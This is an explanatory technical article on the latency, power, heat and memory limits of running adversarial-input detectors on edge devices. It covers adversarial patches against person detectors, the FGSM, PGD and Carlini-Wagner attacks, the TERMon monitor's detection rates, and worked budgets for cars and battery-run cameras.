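# Running attack detectors on edge devices: latency, power and memory limits on real-time adversarial detection

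## What an attack detector does, and what an edge device has to spare

An attack detector flags adversarial inputs (also called adversarial examples), which someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model fail. An edge device is a computer that runs its model where the data is collected, such as in a camera, drone, car, factory sensor or phone, rather than in a data centre. The detector shares the device's small processor, limited memory and limited power supply with the main model, which does the device's actual job. It often has to finish before anything acts on the main model's output. These limits rule out some detectors and force designers to simplify others, and a simpler detector may be easier to evade for an attacker who knows how it works.

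### A camera and a printed square

Suppose a camera module watches a doorway at night and raises an alarm when its model detects a person. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) showed in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* how an intruder might get past such a camera by holding up a printed square about 40 cm on a side. A pattern like this, which covers only part of the scene, is called an adversarial patch.

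To make the square, the researchers started from random pixels and pasted them onto photographs of people. They ran YOLOv2, a popular model that finds objects in a single pass, on these images and changed the square's pixels step by step to lower the model's objectness score, which rates how likely it is that an object is present. Two extra terms in the optimisation favoured printable colours and smooth transitions. The researchers also rotated the square by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise and varied its brightness, all at random, so that the pattern would still work when filmed by a real camera.

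With the patch, the model found only 26.46% of the people it had found without it. With a square of random noise instead, it found 87.14%, so most of the loss comes from the patch's pattern rather than from covering part of the body. These figures come from patches pasted digitally into test images. The team tested the printed patch only on video, where it worked quite well as long as the person held it in the right place. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different architecture.

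Later work has targeted that last weakness. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of one model while making the patch and expects it to work on unknown models too. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports experiments in which volunteers walked in front of a surveillance system, which detected them without the patch and missed them with it. The effect was strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres and persisted through turns of 30 degrees to either side.

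When the patch works, the camera's output shows an empty doorway, just as it does for nearly every other frame of the night. There is no error message, and there may not even be a low-confidence bounding box. Any evidence of the attack has to come from somewhere other than this output.

### Small perturbations and three standard attacks

An attacker using a patch can change the pixels inside it without limit but leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. A small perturbation may change every pixel, but so slightly that a person usually sees no difference. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why small perturbations work. In a weighted sum of n inputs, where the weights have average size m, moving every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The effect on the sum therefore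 grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

Perturbations mostly suit an attacker who has access to the digital image, although some still work when photographed. An attacker using a patch needs only a printer. Even so, tests of attack detectors rely heavily on three methods of generating perturbations.

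The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the model's error. The altered input is x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original input x. FGSM takes a single step, so it is quick but rather crude.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, pulling the result back into the allowed range around the original image after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points and kept reaching similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better.

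The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) minimise the size of the change plus c·f(x′), where f(x′) is zero or negative exactly when the model gives that label, and they search for the smallest constant c that still succeeds. To compare versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps each, a total of 200,000 steps per image.

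That last figure shows the attacker's advantage. An attacker can spend hours or days preparing an input or a patch on a large computer, while the device has to check each frame as it arrives.

### Alarms, tougher models and cleaned inputs

A detector reports whether an input looks like an attack, without changing the input or the main model. The device's software or an operator then has to act on the result. Other defenses exist, but they have their own drawbacks.

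One defence is to train a model that attacks fool less often. In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem, in which the attack finds the allowed change δ that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), and training finds the model parameters θ that minimise the average of that maximum loss over the data. The device then doesn't have to run a separate check. But their model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, got only 46% of images right under their strongest attacks. They also found that robust models need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones, which means more computation on the edge device for every input. In *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*, Savva,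 Demirel and colleagues (2026) note that the benefit of adversarial training drops significantly when engineers store the parameters as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, a common step in fitting a model onto small hardware.

Purification cleans each input before the main model sees it. In the diffusion version, the device adds noise to the image and a generative model then removes it, ideally along with the attacker's perturbation. This often takes hundreds of denoising steps. Savva and colleagues cut the number of steps and trained a smaller model to imitate the large one. The result ran up to 60 times faster, was over 85% smaller, and raised accuracy under a strong adaptive attack (one built with knowledge of the defence) from 55.7% to 74.3%. Purification alone does not alert anyone to an attack.

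Detecting unusual inputs is a different task from detecting attacks, though the two are easily confused. Fog, a dirty lens or an object missing from the training data can produce unusual inputs, called out-of-distribution inputs, without any attacker. Sateesan and Dushku (2026) tested a monitor called TERMon on both out-of-distribution inputs and attacks. TERMon is a small circuit that compares eight numbers from each run of the main model with the ranges those numbers took on clean inputs. It flagged 76.2% of images with severely corrupted contrast and 15.3% of images with heavy artificial fog, but only 1.3% of successful FGSM attacks. A naturally degraded image can lie much further from the normal range than an attack does, which makes sense because attackers deliberately keep their changes small.

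### Score, threshold and operating point

Most detectors give each input a score, which should be higher for attacks, and flag every input whose score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates, so neither is very informative without the other. The threshold a detector uses, which fixes both rates, is its operating point. TERMon uses eight ranges instead of a single threshold, and Sateesan and Dushku set the width of these ranges to allow false positives on about 1% of clean inputs. The following counts from their CIFAR-10 tests are calculated from the percentages they published.

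| Inputs | Total | Flagged | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 8,000 | about 82 | about 7,918 | false-positive rate 1.03% |
| Successful PGD attacks | 3,339 | about 538 | about 2,801 | detection rate 16.1% |
| Successful FGSM attacks | 3,233 | about 42 | about 3,191 | detection rate 1.3% |

TERMon flags FGSM attacks hardly more often than it flags harmless images, so an alarm is almost no evidence of one. It does better on PGD attacks but still misses five in six. These attackers knew nothing about the monitor. TERMon's designers found it effective against corrupted model weights and don't claim that it protects against adversarial inputs.

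Sateesan and Dushku attacked 4,000 images with each method and counted only the attacks that changed the main model's answer. Also counting the failed attempts could give a different detection rate for the same detector.

Many papers sum up a detector with one number, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which covers all thresholds; 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch very little at a low false-positive rate. For example, one of TERMon's eight numbers, the entropy of the model's output (how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes), reached an AUROC of 0.836 at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, but it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers at a false-positive rate of 1%. A device that checks every frame of a video can tolerate few false alarms, so the detection rate at a low false-positive rate is more useful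 than the AUROC.

### What the hardware offers

The smallest of these devices is the microcontroller, a single chip that holds a processor and its memory. The data sheet for STMicroelectronics' *STM32U5Fxxx* (2025) lists a 160 MHz processor that draws 18.6 microamps per megahertz at 3.3 volts, or about 10 milliwatts at full speed. Some newer chips add an accelerator for neural networks. The accelerator in STMicroelectronics' *STM32N647A0* peaks at 600 billion operations per second. At the efficiency the company gives for its *STM32N6* range, 3 trillion operations per second per watt, the accelerator alone would draw roughly 0.2 watts.

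A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic a designer can wire up for one task. Designers measure its size by the number of lookup tables, or small logic cells, it contains. Sateesan and Dushku used a Zynq-7020, which pairs an FPGA with an ordinary Arm processor. TERMon took up 3,733 of its lookup tables, or 7.02%.

The next group is modules with a graphics processor (GPU), such as NVIDIA's Jetson range. NVIDIA advertises 67 trillion operations per second (TOPS) for the Jetson Orin Nano 8GB, but its data sheet (NVIDIA, 2026) shows that this figure applies to sparse models, in which a fixed pattern of weights is zero. An ordinary dense model gets at most 33 TOPS, and at most 20 outside the fastest power mode. The largest module in NVIDIA's comparison of the range, the Jetson T5000 in the AGX Thor kit, has sixteen times the Orin Nano's memory but draws up to 130 watts, which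 is more than a small drone could supply, though a car might manage it.

| Device | Working memory | Peak compute | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (STM32U5F) | 3 MB | 160 MHz processor | about 10 mW |
| Microcontroller with accelerator (STM32N6) | 4.2 MB | 0.6 TOPS | about 0.2 W, accelerator only |
| Small FPGA (Zynq-7020) | small on-chip blocks; TERMon uses none | about 53,200 lookup tables | 0.15 W estimated for the TERMon design |
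| GPU module (Jetson Orin Nano 8GB) | 8 GB | 33 TOPS, dense | 7 to 25 W |
| Large GPU module (Jetson AGX Thor) | 128 GB | 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second, sparse | 40 to 130 W |

Many phones have a neural accelerator and several gigabytes of memory, so their specifications are close to those of the smaller Jetson modules. But a phone runs on a battery in a thin case with no fan, and a detector has to share the phone's memory and processor with other apps.

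All of these figures are totals, and the detector can use only what the main model leaves free. A 640 by 480 colour frame takes up 0.92 MB at one byte per colour channel. A detector that needs its own copy of the frame therefore uses more than a fifth of the STM32N6's working memory. If it stores the copy as 32-bit numbers, it needs 3.7 MB, which is nearly all of that memory. Either copy is negligible on the Orin Nano, where compute and heat are more likely to be the limits, because designers usually buy a bigger module to run a bigger main model.

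### Why the check stays on the device, and what it can look at

Savva and colleagues give the usual reasons for running models on edge devices. Sending data to a server adds delay and uses bandwidth, connections drop out, and the data are often personal. These reasons apply to the detector too, although a server could run a much heavier one. Uncompressed frames of the size above, at 30 a second, come to about 220 megabits per second. Compression greatly reduces that, but it also discards fine detail, which is where a small perturbation sits. The radio also draws on the same battery as the processor, and an attacker can disable a remote detector by jamming the link.

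A detector on the device can take its signal from four places. The most direct is the input, where a patch may stand out as an odd region and a perturbation may disturb the fine texture. This check can run before the main model starts. TERMon takes two of its eight numbers from the input, the mean and the spread of the pixel values.

A detector can also use the main model's internal values. As an image passes through a neural network, each layer produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the scores for each class. The device computes all of these anyway, so using them can add little computation, provided that the chip gives access to them and the detector's own arithmetic is light. TERMon gets its remaining six numbers this way. Its comparison step takes two clock cycles, about 15 nanoseconds at top speed, but that excludes computing the eight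 numbers, which the prototype does in software on the Arm processor.

A detector can also run the main model more than once, for example on the original image and on a blurred copy, and compare the outputs. A harmless image should give much the same output both times, but blurring may disrupt an attack that depends on exact pixel values and so change the output. Each extra run takes about as much computation as the first, unless the detector uses a smaller model for the repeat.

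Finally, the power a chip draws varies with the numbers it processes, so a sensor may detect an abnormal run without access to the model. UniGuard, a detector for FPGA accelerators that Sateesan and Dushku compare with their own, tracks this variation with a small voltage sensor on the chip, but the model that classifies the readings runs elsewhere.

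## How much time a detector may take

Other work takes up most of the time before the device has to act, and the detector has to run in what remains, whichever signal it uses.

### The latency budget

Latency is the time from the arrival of one input to the release of its result. The latency budget is the part of a deadline that remains for the detector after everything else has taken its share:

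latency budget = deadline − sensing − main model − decision − actuation

Sensing includes exposing the image and reading it off the camera chip. In the decision step, software turns the main model's output into a command, such as to brake. Actuation is the time the brakes need to respond. Suppose a car has to respond within 100 ms of the start of an exposure. If sensing takes 10 ms, the main model 40 ms, the decision 10 ms and actuation 20 ms, the detector has 20 ms left.

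Real deadlines vary a good deal between uses. For driving, *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark for car computers. In one of its two tests, frames arrive at a fixed rate. At 15 frames a second, for example, a computer that has to finish each frame before the next one arrives has about 67 ms. The main model can easily use all of that. On a V100, a GPU built for data centres, the benchmark's reference version of BEVFormer-tiny took 100 ms to locate objects in three dimensions from six camera images. SSD, an older object detector, took 592 ms for a single 8-megapixel image. Chip makers can speed these versions up considerably, but until they do, neither leaves any time for an attack detector at that frame rate.

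*Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists drone navigation among the uses of real-time object detection. It sets a limit of 33.3 ms per frame at the standard rate of 30 frames a second, and 16.6 ms for demanding tasks at 60. These limits come from the camera's frame rate, not from the drone's speed or its distance from obstacles, so a slow inspection drone might manage with more time. The paper also requires the step that removes duplicate boxes around the same object to take less than T − T_backbone, where T is the time per frame and T_backbone is the neural network's running time. An attack detector would have to share that remaining time with the duplicate-removal step.

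A small main model can leave most of the frame time free. In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson*, Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025) ran YOLOv8n, a small object detector, at about 210 images a second on a Jetson Orin Nano. That is roughly 5 ms per image, which leaves about 28 ms of a 33 ms frame for everything else.

Keyword spotting allows even more time. The industry consortium MLCommons added a streaming test to version 1.3 of MLPerf Tiny, its benchmark suite for very small devices. The device listens to 20 minutes of noisy audio containing the word "Marvin" 50 times, and a detection counts only if it comes within one second of the end of the word. Nordic Semiconductor lists a running time of 4.5 ms for the small network in MLPerf Tiny's other keyword test. An attack detector could take a hundred times as long and still finish within the second.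 Syntiant (2025) reports that the streaming test keeps its NDP120 chip busy only about 2% of the time, so the processor also has time to spare between runs. On a device like this, the battery is more likely than the deadline to limit the detector.

### Latency and throughput

Throughput is the number of inputs a device finishes per second. It can be high even when each input takes a long time, so a throughput figure doesn't show whether a detector meets a deadline.

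Batching, which means running several images through a network together, can raise throughput but also increase latency. When Chakraborty and colleagues ran YOLOv8n on batches of 16 images, throughput rose from about 210 to 320 images a second, but each batch took about 50 ms. With a single camera at 30 frames a second, the first frame of a batch would also wait 500 ms for the sixteenth to arrive, so its latency would grow from 5 ms to 550 ms.

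A detector's effect on latency and throughput depends on how the designer combines it with the main model. Let M be the main model's time, D the detector's time and X the time to transfer data between two processors.

When one processor runs the main model and the detector in series, latency is the sum of their running times, M + D, and throughput is 1/(M + D).

In a parallel setup, the detector runs on its own processor at the same time as the main model. Latency is max(M, D) + X, which is the longer of the main model's time (M) and the detector's time (D), plus the transfer time (X). This may slightly overestimate latency, because part of the transfer can overlap with the main model's run.

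In a pipeline, the detector also has its own processor, but it starts on a frame only after the main model finishes it. The main model meanwhile moves on to the next frame. A detector that needs the main model's output or activations often has to work this way. The slowest stage sets the throughput, which is 1/max(M, D) if transfers overlap with other work. Each frame still passes through every stage, so latency is M + X + D.

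The table applies these formulas to the car above, with a 30 ms detector and a 5 ms transfer. Sensing, decision and actuation add 40 ms in every row. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, or 14 cm in 10 ms.

| Arrangement | Main model and detector | Total delay | Frames per second | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 40 ms | 80 ms | 25 | 1.11 m |
| Series | 40 + 30 = 70 ms | 110 ms | 14 | 1.53 m |
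| Parallel | max(40, 30) + 5 = 45 ms | 85 ms | 22 | 1.18 m |
| Pipeline | 40 + 5 + 30 = 75 ms | 115 ms | 25 | 1.60 m |

Only the parallel arrangement meets the 100 ms deadline. The detector runs for more than 20 ms but adds only 5 ms to the total, and its 20 ms budget applies to the added time. The pipeline keeps the full 25 frames a second but has the longest delay.

Throughput matters too, because frames queue if the device processes them more slowly than the camera delivers them. At 20 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 50 ms, but the series arrangement needs 70 ms for each. Every frame then waits 20 ms longer than the one before it, and after 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, the delay has grown by one second. The software has to skip frames to avoid this.

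The transfer time is small in this example, but it can make up most of the delay. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) presents a detector that reads a microcontroller's power draw. Paul and Zuzak calculate that an alert from a second chip takes 12.6 ms over a fast link and 871 ms over a slow one, and nearly all of the difference is transfer time.

### Blocking and non-blocking checks

A blocking check holds back the main model's output until the detector has cleared the input. A non-blocking check runs alongside the main model and raises an alarm, possibly after the device has used the output. AdvScan can work in either mode.

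The latency budget applies to blocking checks. A non-blocking check doesn't delay the main model's output unless the two compete for the same hardware. But it still has a deadline, because its alarm is useful only if it comes before the harm becomes irreversible.

Unlocking a door is a good case for a blocking check. Suppose a camera's model recognises a resident's face and a motor then draws the bolt. A resident would barely notice a half-second wait, but an alarm half a second late is of little use if an intruder is already inside. If the bolt takes 300 ms to move and the detector takes only 200 ms, however, the software can start the motor without waiting for the check and reverse it if the detector raises an alarm, because the check still finishes before the door is open.

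Braking is harder, because a blocking check delays every frame, including the harmless ones. In the example above, the car travels another 42 cm during a 30 ms check in series before it brakes for a real pedestrian. If the system instead releases each output at once, the next frame can correct a momentary error. At 15 frames a second, that frame comes 67 ms later, after the car has travelled 93 cm. But an adversarial patch on someone's coat stays in view and may fool the model frame after frame. The detector then has to correct the error, and the car acts on a wrong output until the alarm arrives.

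As a compromise, the software can immediately pass on braking commands but hold back commands to release the brakes or speed up until the detector has cleared the frame. This doesn't help if the car is cruising towards a pedestrian whom the patch has hidden, because there is no new command to hold back. In that case, the alarm itself has to slow the car.

A detector that can slow or stop a car may do so by mistake, and a false alarm that triggers an emergency stop on a motorway may cause irreversible harm through a collision. The software could wait for three flagged frames in a row before it stops the car. At 15 frames a second, this delays the response by 133 ms, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.85 metres. Waiting helps only with momentary false alarms, since a harmless poster that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again in the next two frames. A gentler response may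 be safer, such as easing off the accelerator and relying more on radar, which a printed pattern is unlikely to fool.

A blocking check also needs a rule for what the device does when the detector runs late on a frame. An attacker who can slow the detector down can get past it if the device releases the output anyway, or can stop the device from acting at all if it keeps waiting. The delay may well be deliberate, since attackers can design inputs that take longer to process, as Wang and colleagues describe.

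### Why an average time is not enough

Suppose a detector takes 15 ms on 98 frames out of 100 and 60 ms on the other two. Its average of 15.9 ms fits a 20 ms budget, but at 15 frames a second it exceeds that budget about once every three seconds.

Engineers therefore measure tail latency, such as the 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of inputs finish. For this detector, it is 60 ms. Designers also need to be careful with percentiles when they combine components. If the main model and the detector each overrun their share of the time on 1% of frames, independently of each other, at least one of them overruns on almost 2% of frames.

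*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes a test that gives a system one input at a time and scores it on its 90th-percentile latency. At 15 frames a second, that score doesn't show how long the slowest one or two frames in every second take. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page lists a stricter metric for cars, the 99.9th percentile, which leaves out only one frame in a thousand, or about one every 67 seconds.

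Slow runs are rare, so high percentiles take many measurements. For a percentile p, written as a fraction, and a margin of error e, the number of runs needed at 99% confidence is

n = 2.576² × p(1 − p) / e²

*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* lists 23,886 runs to estimate 90th-percentile latency with a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points, and 262,742 runs for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.05. Estimating the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.005 would require about 2.65 million runs, or two days at 15 frames a second. MLCommons uses 100,000 frames in its fixed-rate test for cars, which gives a rougher estimate in under two hours at that speed. Few public results exist for that test. Shojaei and colleagues count only one submission that used a fixed frame rate among the nine in the first round, in July 2025.

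The slowest of 100,000 runs may not be the worst case, which is the longest time the system could ever take. More measurements can reveal slower runs, but they can't prove an upper limit. Proving one requires analyzing the program and the chip, which is difficult for a GPU whose clock speed and memory traffic keep changing.

### Two models on one chip

The formula for the parallel arrangement assumes that the detector has its own processor. On many small boards, the detector and the main model share the GPU, memory and power supply, so each can slow the other down.

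In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) ran two copies of the same image classifier on one Jetson Orin Nano. The copies can stand in for a main model and a detector of equal size. The researchers first found the highest rate at which one copy, running alone, finished every inference on time in repeated batches of 1,000. They then kept that copy at that rate, gradually sped up the other from one inference a second, and counted how often the first copy was late.

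Small and large networks missed their deadlines to a similar degree, which the researchers hadn't expected. The likely cause was power. With both copies running, the board drew close to 20 watts, and the GPU's clock speed suddenly dropped to about half its maximum. They repeated the test on a Jetson AGX Orin, which can draw much more power, giving each copy the same number of GPU cores as before and fixing the clock at the Orin Nano's top speed. The first copy then missed far fewer deadlines.

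In some of these tests, Martín and colleagues used an NVIDIA feature called Green Contexts to reserve half of the Orin Nano's GPU cores for each copy. The feature divides the cores but not the memory or the power supply, and it didn't prevent missed deadlines on that board. Reserving half the cores also slows the main model even when the detector is idle. The following times are calculated from the highest rates each network could sustain alone.

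| Network | Time per image, whole GPU | Time per image, half the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 7.5 ms | 12.7 ms |
| ResNet18 | 7.9 ms | 14.3 ms |
| ConvNeXt Base | 17.2 ms | 28.6 ms |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.2 ms | 27.8 ms |
| ViT-L/32 | 23.8 ms | 41.7 ms |
| ConvNeXt Large | 30.3 ms | 55.6 ms |

With half the GPU, the networks take 1.6 to 1.8 times as long. The 40 ms main model in the earlier example would take 64 to 73 ms, about the same as the 70 ms for running it and the detector in series. Splitting a busy GPU between two models therefore saves little time over running them in series.

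A small detector on a large board is more likely to run alongside another model without interference. Martín and colleagues ran four copies of ResNet18 at once on the AGX Orin and saw no interference, because the copies left much of the GPU idle.

The number of programs running at once can affect latency as much as their size does. Chakraborty and colleagues ran up to eight copies of ResNet50, an image classifier, as separate processes on an Orin Nano. Each inference took 1 to 2 ms with one or two processes, about 30 times as long with four, and about 70 times as long with eight. Much of the delay came from the CPU, which has to launch each operation on the GPU. According to the researchers, only three of the board's six CPU cores handle heavy work, so four or more processes have to take turns. A device that already runs three demanding programs could slow down in the same way if a detector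 is added.

Two processes caused no trouble in Chakraborty and colleagues' measurements, but they did in those of Martín and colleagues. The two teams used different networks. Chakraborty and colleagues also report average durations, which can stay steady even when occasional runs are late. Martín and colleagues counted every late run, and one of their networks was already running as fast as it could. A detector that shares a GPU with an often idle main model may do better than Martín's results suggest.

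### Cold starts and hot boards

The first few inferences after start-up are often slow because the software is still loading the model and reserving memory. Chakraborty and colleagues, like most people who measure speed, ran the model for a while before timing it. This method suits a car, where the model runs continuously, but a doorbell camera that sleeps until something moves may do all of its important work during those first slow inferences.

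In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust tested attack detection for unmanned aircraft on an AGX Orin, using sets of 10,000 images. When they processed one set after another, GPU warm-up and filling memory distorted their hardware readings, and the model sometimes stalled on large datasets. They switched to taking one image from each set in turn, which spread the effects of rising temperature evenly, and cleared temporary data from memory after every image. Software on an aircraft could clear its memory in the same way, but doing so between frames would use some of the latency budget.

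A useful timing test therefore runs the main model and the detector together at the camera's real frame rate, both from a cold start and after the board has heated up. In the car example, if the main model's 99.9th-percentile time under these conditions is 55 ms instead of the 40 ms assumed earlier, the detector's budget falls from 20 ms to 5 ms.

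## What a detector costs in power, heat and memory

A detector that fits the latency budget may still drain the battery, overheat the device or need more memory than the device has.

### Power, energy per check and average power

Power is the rate at which hardware uses energy, in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy per check is the energy a detector uses to examine one input, in joules, and equals the extra power it draws multiplied by the time it runs. Average power spreads that energy over time:

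average power = standby power + energy per check × checks per second

Standby power is the power hardware draws while it waits for inputs. A detector on the main model's chip adds little standby power, because that chip has to wait for inputs anyway, but putting the detector on a separate chip adds all of that chip's standby power.

The hardware that does best on one of these measures can do worse on another. In *Is Low Power Enough?*, Lee, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) ran MCUNet-in3, a small image classifier, on two microcontrollers, the very low-power Apollo4 Plus and the faster STM32N6, which has a neural-network accelerator. A detector built on a similar network would need similar resources. The average powers below are calculated from their measurements and the chips' data-sheet standby power.

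| | Apollo4 Plus | STM32N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Power while running | 12.5 mW | 515 mW |
| Time per run | 4.15 s | 13.8 ms |
| Energy per run | 51.7 mJ | 7.1 mJ |
| Standby power | 0.051 mW | 0.263 mW |
| Average power at one run a minute | 0.91 mW | 0.38 mW |
| Average power at one run an hour | 0.065 mW | 0.26 mW |

The STM32N6 draws 41 times as much power as the Apollo4 Plus but finishes 300 times faster, so each run takes about a seventh of the energy. At one run an hour, the Apollo4 Plus uses less energy overall, because standby power makes up nearly all of the STM32N6's total. The two use the same amount of energy at about one run every three and a half minutes. The comparison slightly favours the Apollo4 Plus, since its energy figure covers only the processor and the STM32N6's covers the whole board.

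An accelerator usually lowers the energy a network uses per run, but can raise it for very small networks. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos, 2025) measured six networks on a chip with both an ordinary processor core and an accelerator. MobileNetV2 used 21 mJ on the core and 0.40 mJ on the accelerator. A tiny network for recognising handwritten digits used 0.14 mJ on the core and 0.21 mJ on the accelerator, which was active for only 5% of the run. A very small detector may therefore use less energy on the ordinary core, and running it there also leaves the accelerator free for the main model.

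### A battery-run camera

Suppose a doorway camera takes one picture a second and uses the person-detection network from MLPerf Tiny as its main model. It runs on four AA batteries, which Lee and colleagues estimate hold about 49,250 joules. In *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML*, Bartoli, Veronesi and colleagues (2025) ran this network on an STM32N6 and measured 0.444 mJ per run, including loading the image and reporting the result.

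Assume that waking the board and taking the picture use another 10 mJ. For comparison, Moosmann, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *An Energy-Proportional Multimodal and Context-Aware Vision IoT Node*, built a battery-run camera that uses 28.7 mJ to take a picture, find objects in it and report them by radio. With the STM32N6's standby power, the doorway camera draws

0.26 + (10 + 0.44) × 1 = 10.7 mW

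on average, and the batteries last 49,250 J ÷ 0.0107 W, or about 4.6 million seconds. The table adds a light detector, which runs the main model again on a blurred copy of the picture for another 0.444 mJ, and a heavy detector, which runs a network as large as MCUNet-in3 for 7.1 mJ.

| Detector | Average power | Battery life | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 mW | 1,278 hours (53 days) | |
| Light, every picture | 11.2 mW | 1,227 hours (51 days) | 4% |
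| Light, every tenth picture | 10.8 mW | 1,272 hours (53 days) | 0.4% |
| Heavy, every picture | 17.8 mW | 768 hours (32 days) | 40% |
| Heavy, every tenth picture | 11.4 mW | 1,198 hours (50 days) | 6% |

The light detector doubles the energy spent on running models but barely shortens the battery life, because most of the energy goes into waking up and taking pictures. The heavy detector shortens it by three weeks if it checks every picture and by about three days if it checks every tenth one, but checking every tenth picture may miss an attacker who appears in only a few.

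The energy estimate for the light detector is probably too low. Bartoli and colleagues measured only the processor's core, which drew about 150 mW on average over the whole run. The entire STM32N6 board used by Lee and colleagues drew 515 mW while running a network. At that power, the light detector would use 1.5 mJ in the same 2.9 milliseconds and shorten the battery life by about 11% instead of 4%.

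The result also depends on how often the camera wakes. Moosmann and colleagues' device has a second, motion-sensitive camera that draws 0.222 mW and wakes the rest of the device only when something moves. If the doorway camera had a second camera like this and took pictures for 1% of the day, it would draw about 0.59 mW on average, and the heavy detector would shorten its battery life by 11% instead of 40%.

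A detector on its own chip can save standby power by switching off between checks, but starting up also takes energy. In the smart glasses described in *OpenGlass* (2026), a cold start of the processor takes 4.1 mJ and 287 ms, while one run of the gesture-recognition model takes 5.2 mJ. Starting the chip for every check would nearly double the energy each one uses.

### Heat and throttling

Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat. In a sealed case, the chip's temperature settles at roughly the outside temperature plus the chip's average power times its thermal resistance, which is the number of degrees it warms per watt. Suppose a roadside camera has a thermal resistance of 4 °C per watt and its main model draws 10 watts. On a 35 °C day, the chip settles at 75 °C. A detector that adds 3 watts on average raises this to 87 °C.

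A chip with an 85 °C limit lowers its clock speed (throttles) above that temperature. The main model then slows down even if the detector runs on a different processor, because both processors heat the same case. The temperature may take many minutes to settle, so a short speed test can miss the slowdown. Running the detector on only every tenth frame would cut the warming it causes from 12 °C to about 1 °C.

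Embedded modules also throttle when they draw too much power, even if they are cool. They offer several power modes, which cap clock speeds and often the number of active processor cores. A power limit probably also caused the sudden drop in clock speed that Martín and colleagues saw on the Jetson Orin Nano. Such a limit responds to short peaks, so a detector that runs in brief, intense bursts can trigger it even if its average power is low.

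If throttling halved the clock speed, the 40 ms main model in the earlier car example could take up to 80 ms. The other steps take 40 ms, so the car would then miss its 100 ms deadline by 20 ms, before counting the detector's own running time.

A designer can instead choose a slower setting in advance. The energy of each operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage, and a chip can run at a lower voltage if its clock is slower. Bartoli and colleagues lowered the STM32N6's core voltage from 900 to 800 millivolts and its accelerator's clock from 1,000 to 800 MHz. The person-detection network then used 25% less energy, and the whole run took only 5% longer because the processor core, which handles loading and reporting, kept its full speed. If the latency budget allows a few extra milliseconds, the energy saved this way could run part of a detector.

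### What has to fit in memory

A detector may need memory for its weights, for intermediate results, and for reference data that describes normal inputs. Microcontrollers often keep weights in flash, a permanent memory that is larger but slower than working memory. Intermediate results need working memory, which usually runs out first.

A model's file size is a poor predictor of how much memory its buffers need. In Fanariotis and colleagues' tests, MobileNetV2 had 712 KB of weights and FD-MobileNet had only 200 KB, yet each needed about 1 MB for its buffers. In *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026, first presented in 2022), Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues could not run a 300 KB person-detection model on a chip with 1 MB of flash because the model needed more than the chip's 128 KB of working memory. They also found that running a small speech model with an operating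 system raised working memory from 4.1 to 8.1 KB and energy per run by 65%, mostly because of support for hardware that the model didn't use.

Memory use also depends on whether the detector runs after the main model or in parallel with it. If it runs afterwards, it can reuse the same buffers, so the device needs only enough for the larger of the two models rather than enough for both. TinyYolo, the largest network in Fanariotis and colleagues' tests, needs 1.9 MB of buffers. A detector the size of FD-MobileNet would add nothing to that in series but 1 MB in parallel, which is nearly a quarter of the STM32N6's working memory. A detector that reads the main model's activations can also increase the buffers needed, because those activations may have to be kept after the next layer has used them, when the software would normally overwrite them.

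Reference data varies the most in size. Sateesan and Dushku reduced 50,000 clean runs of the main model to thresholds and patterns that take up 5,760 bits, or 720 bytes. A detector that stored 512 activations from each of those runs, at one byte each, would need 25.6 MB. That exceeds the working memory of every microcontroller discussed here, and comparing each input with all of it would require many memory reads.

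Reading a number from memory can take far more energy than calculating with it. In *RobustEdge*, Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) designed a three-layer attack detector and estimated its energy use on a simulated accelerator. They assumed the following energy figures for 16-bit numbers, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
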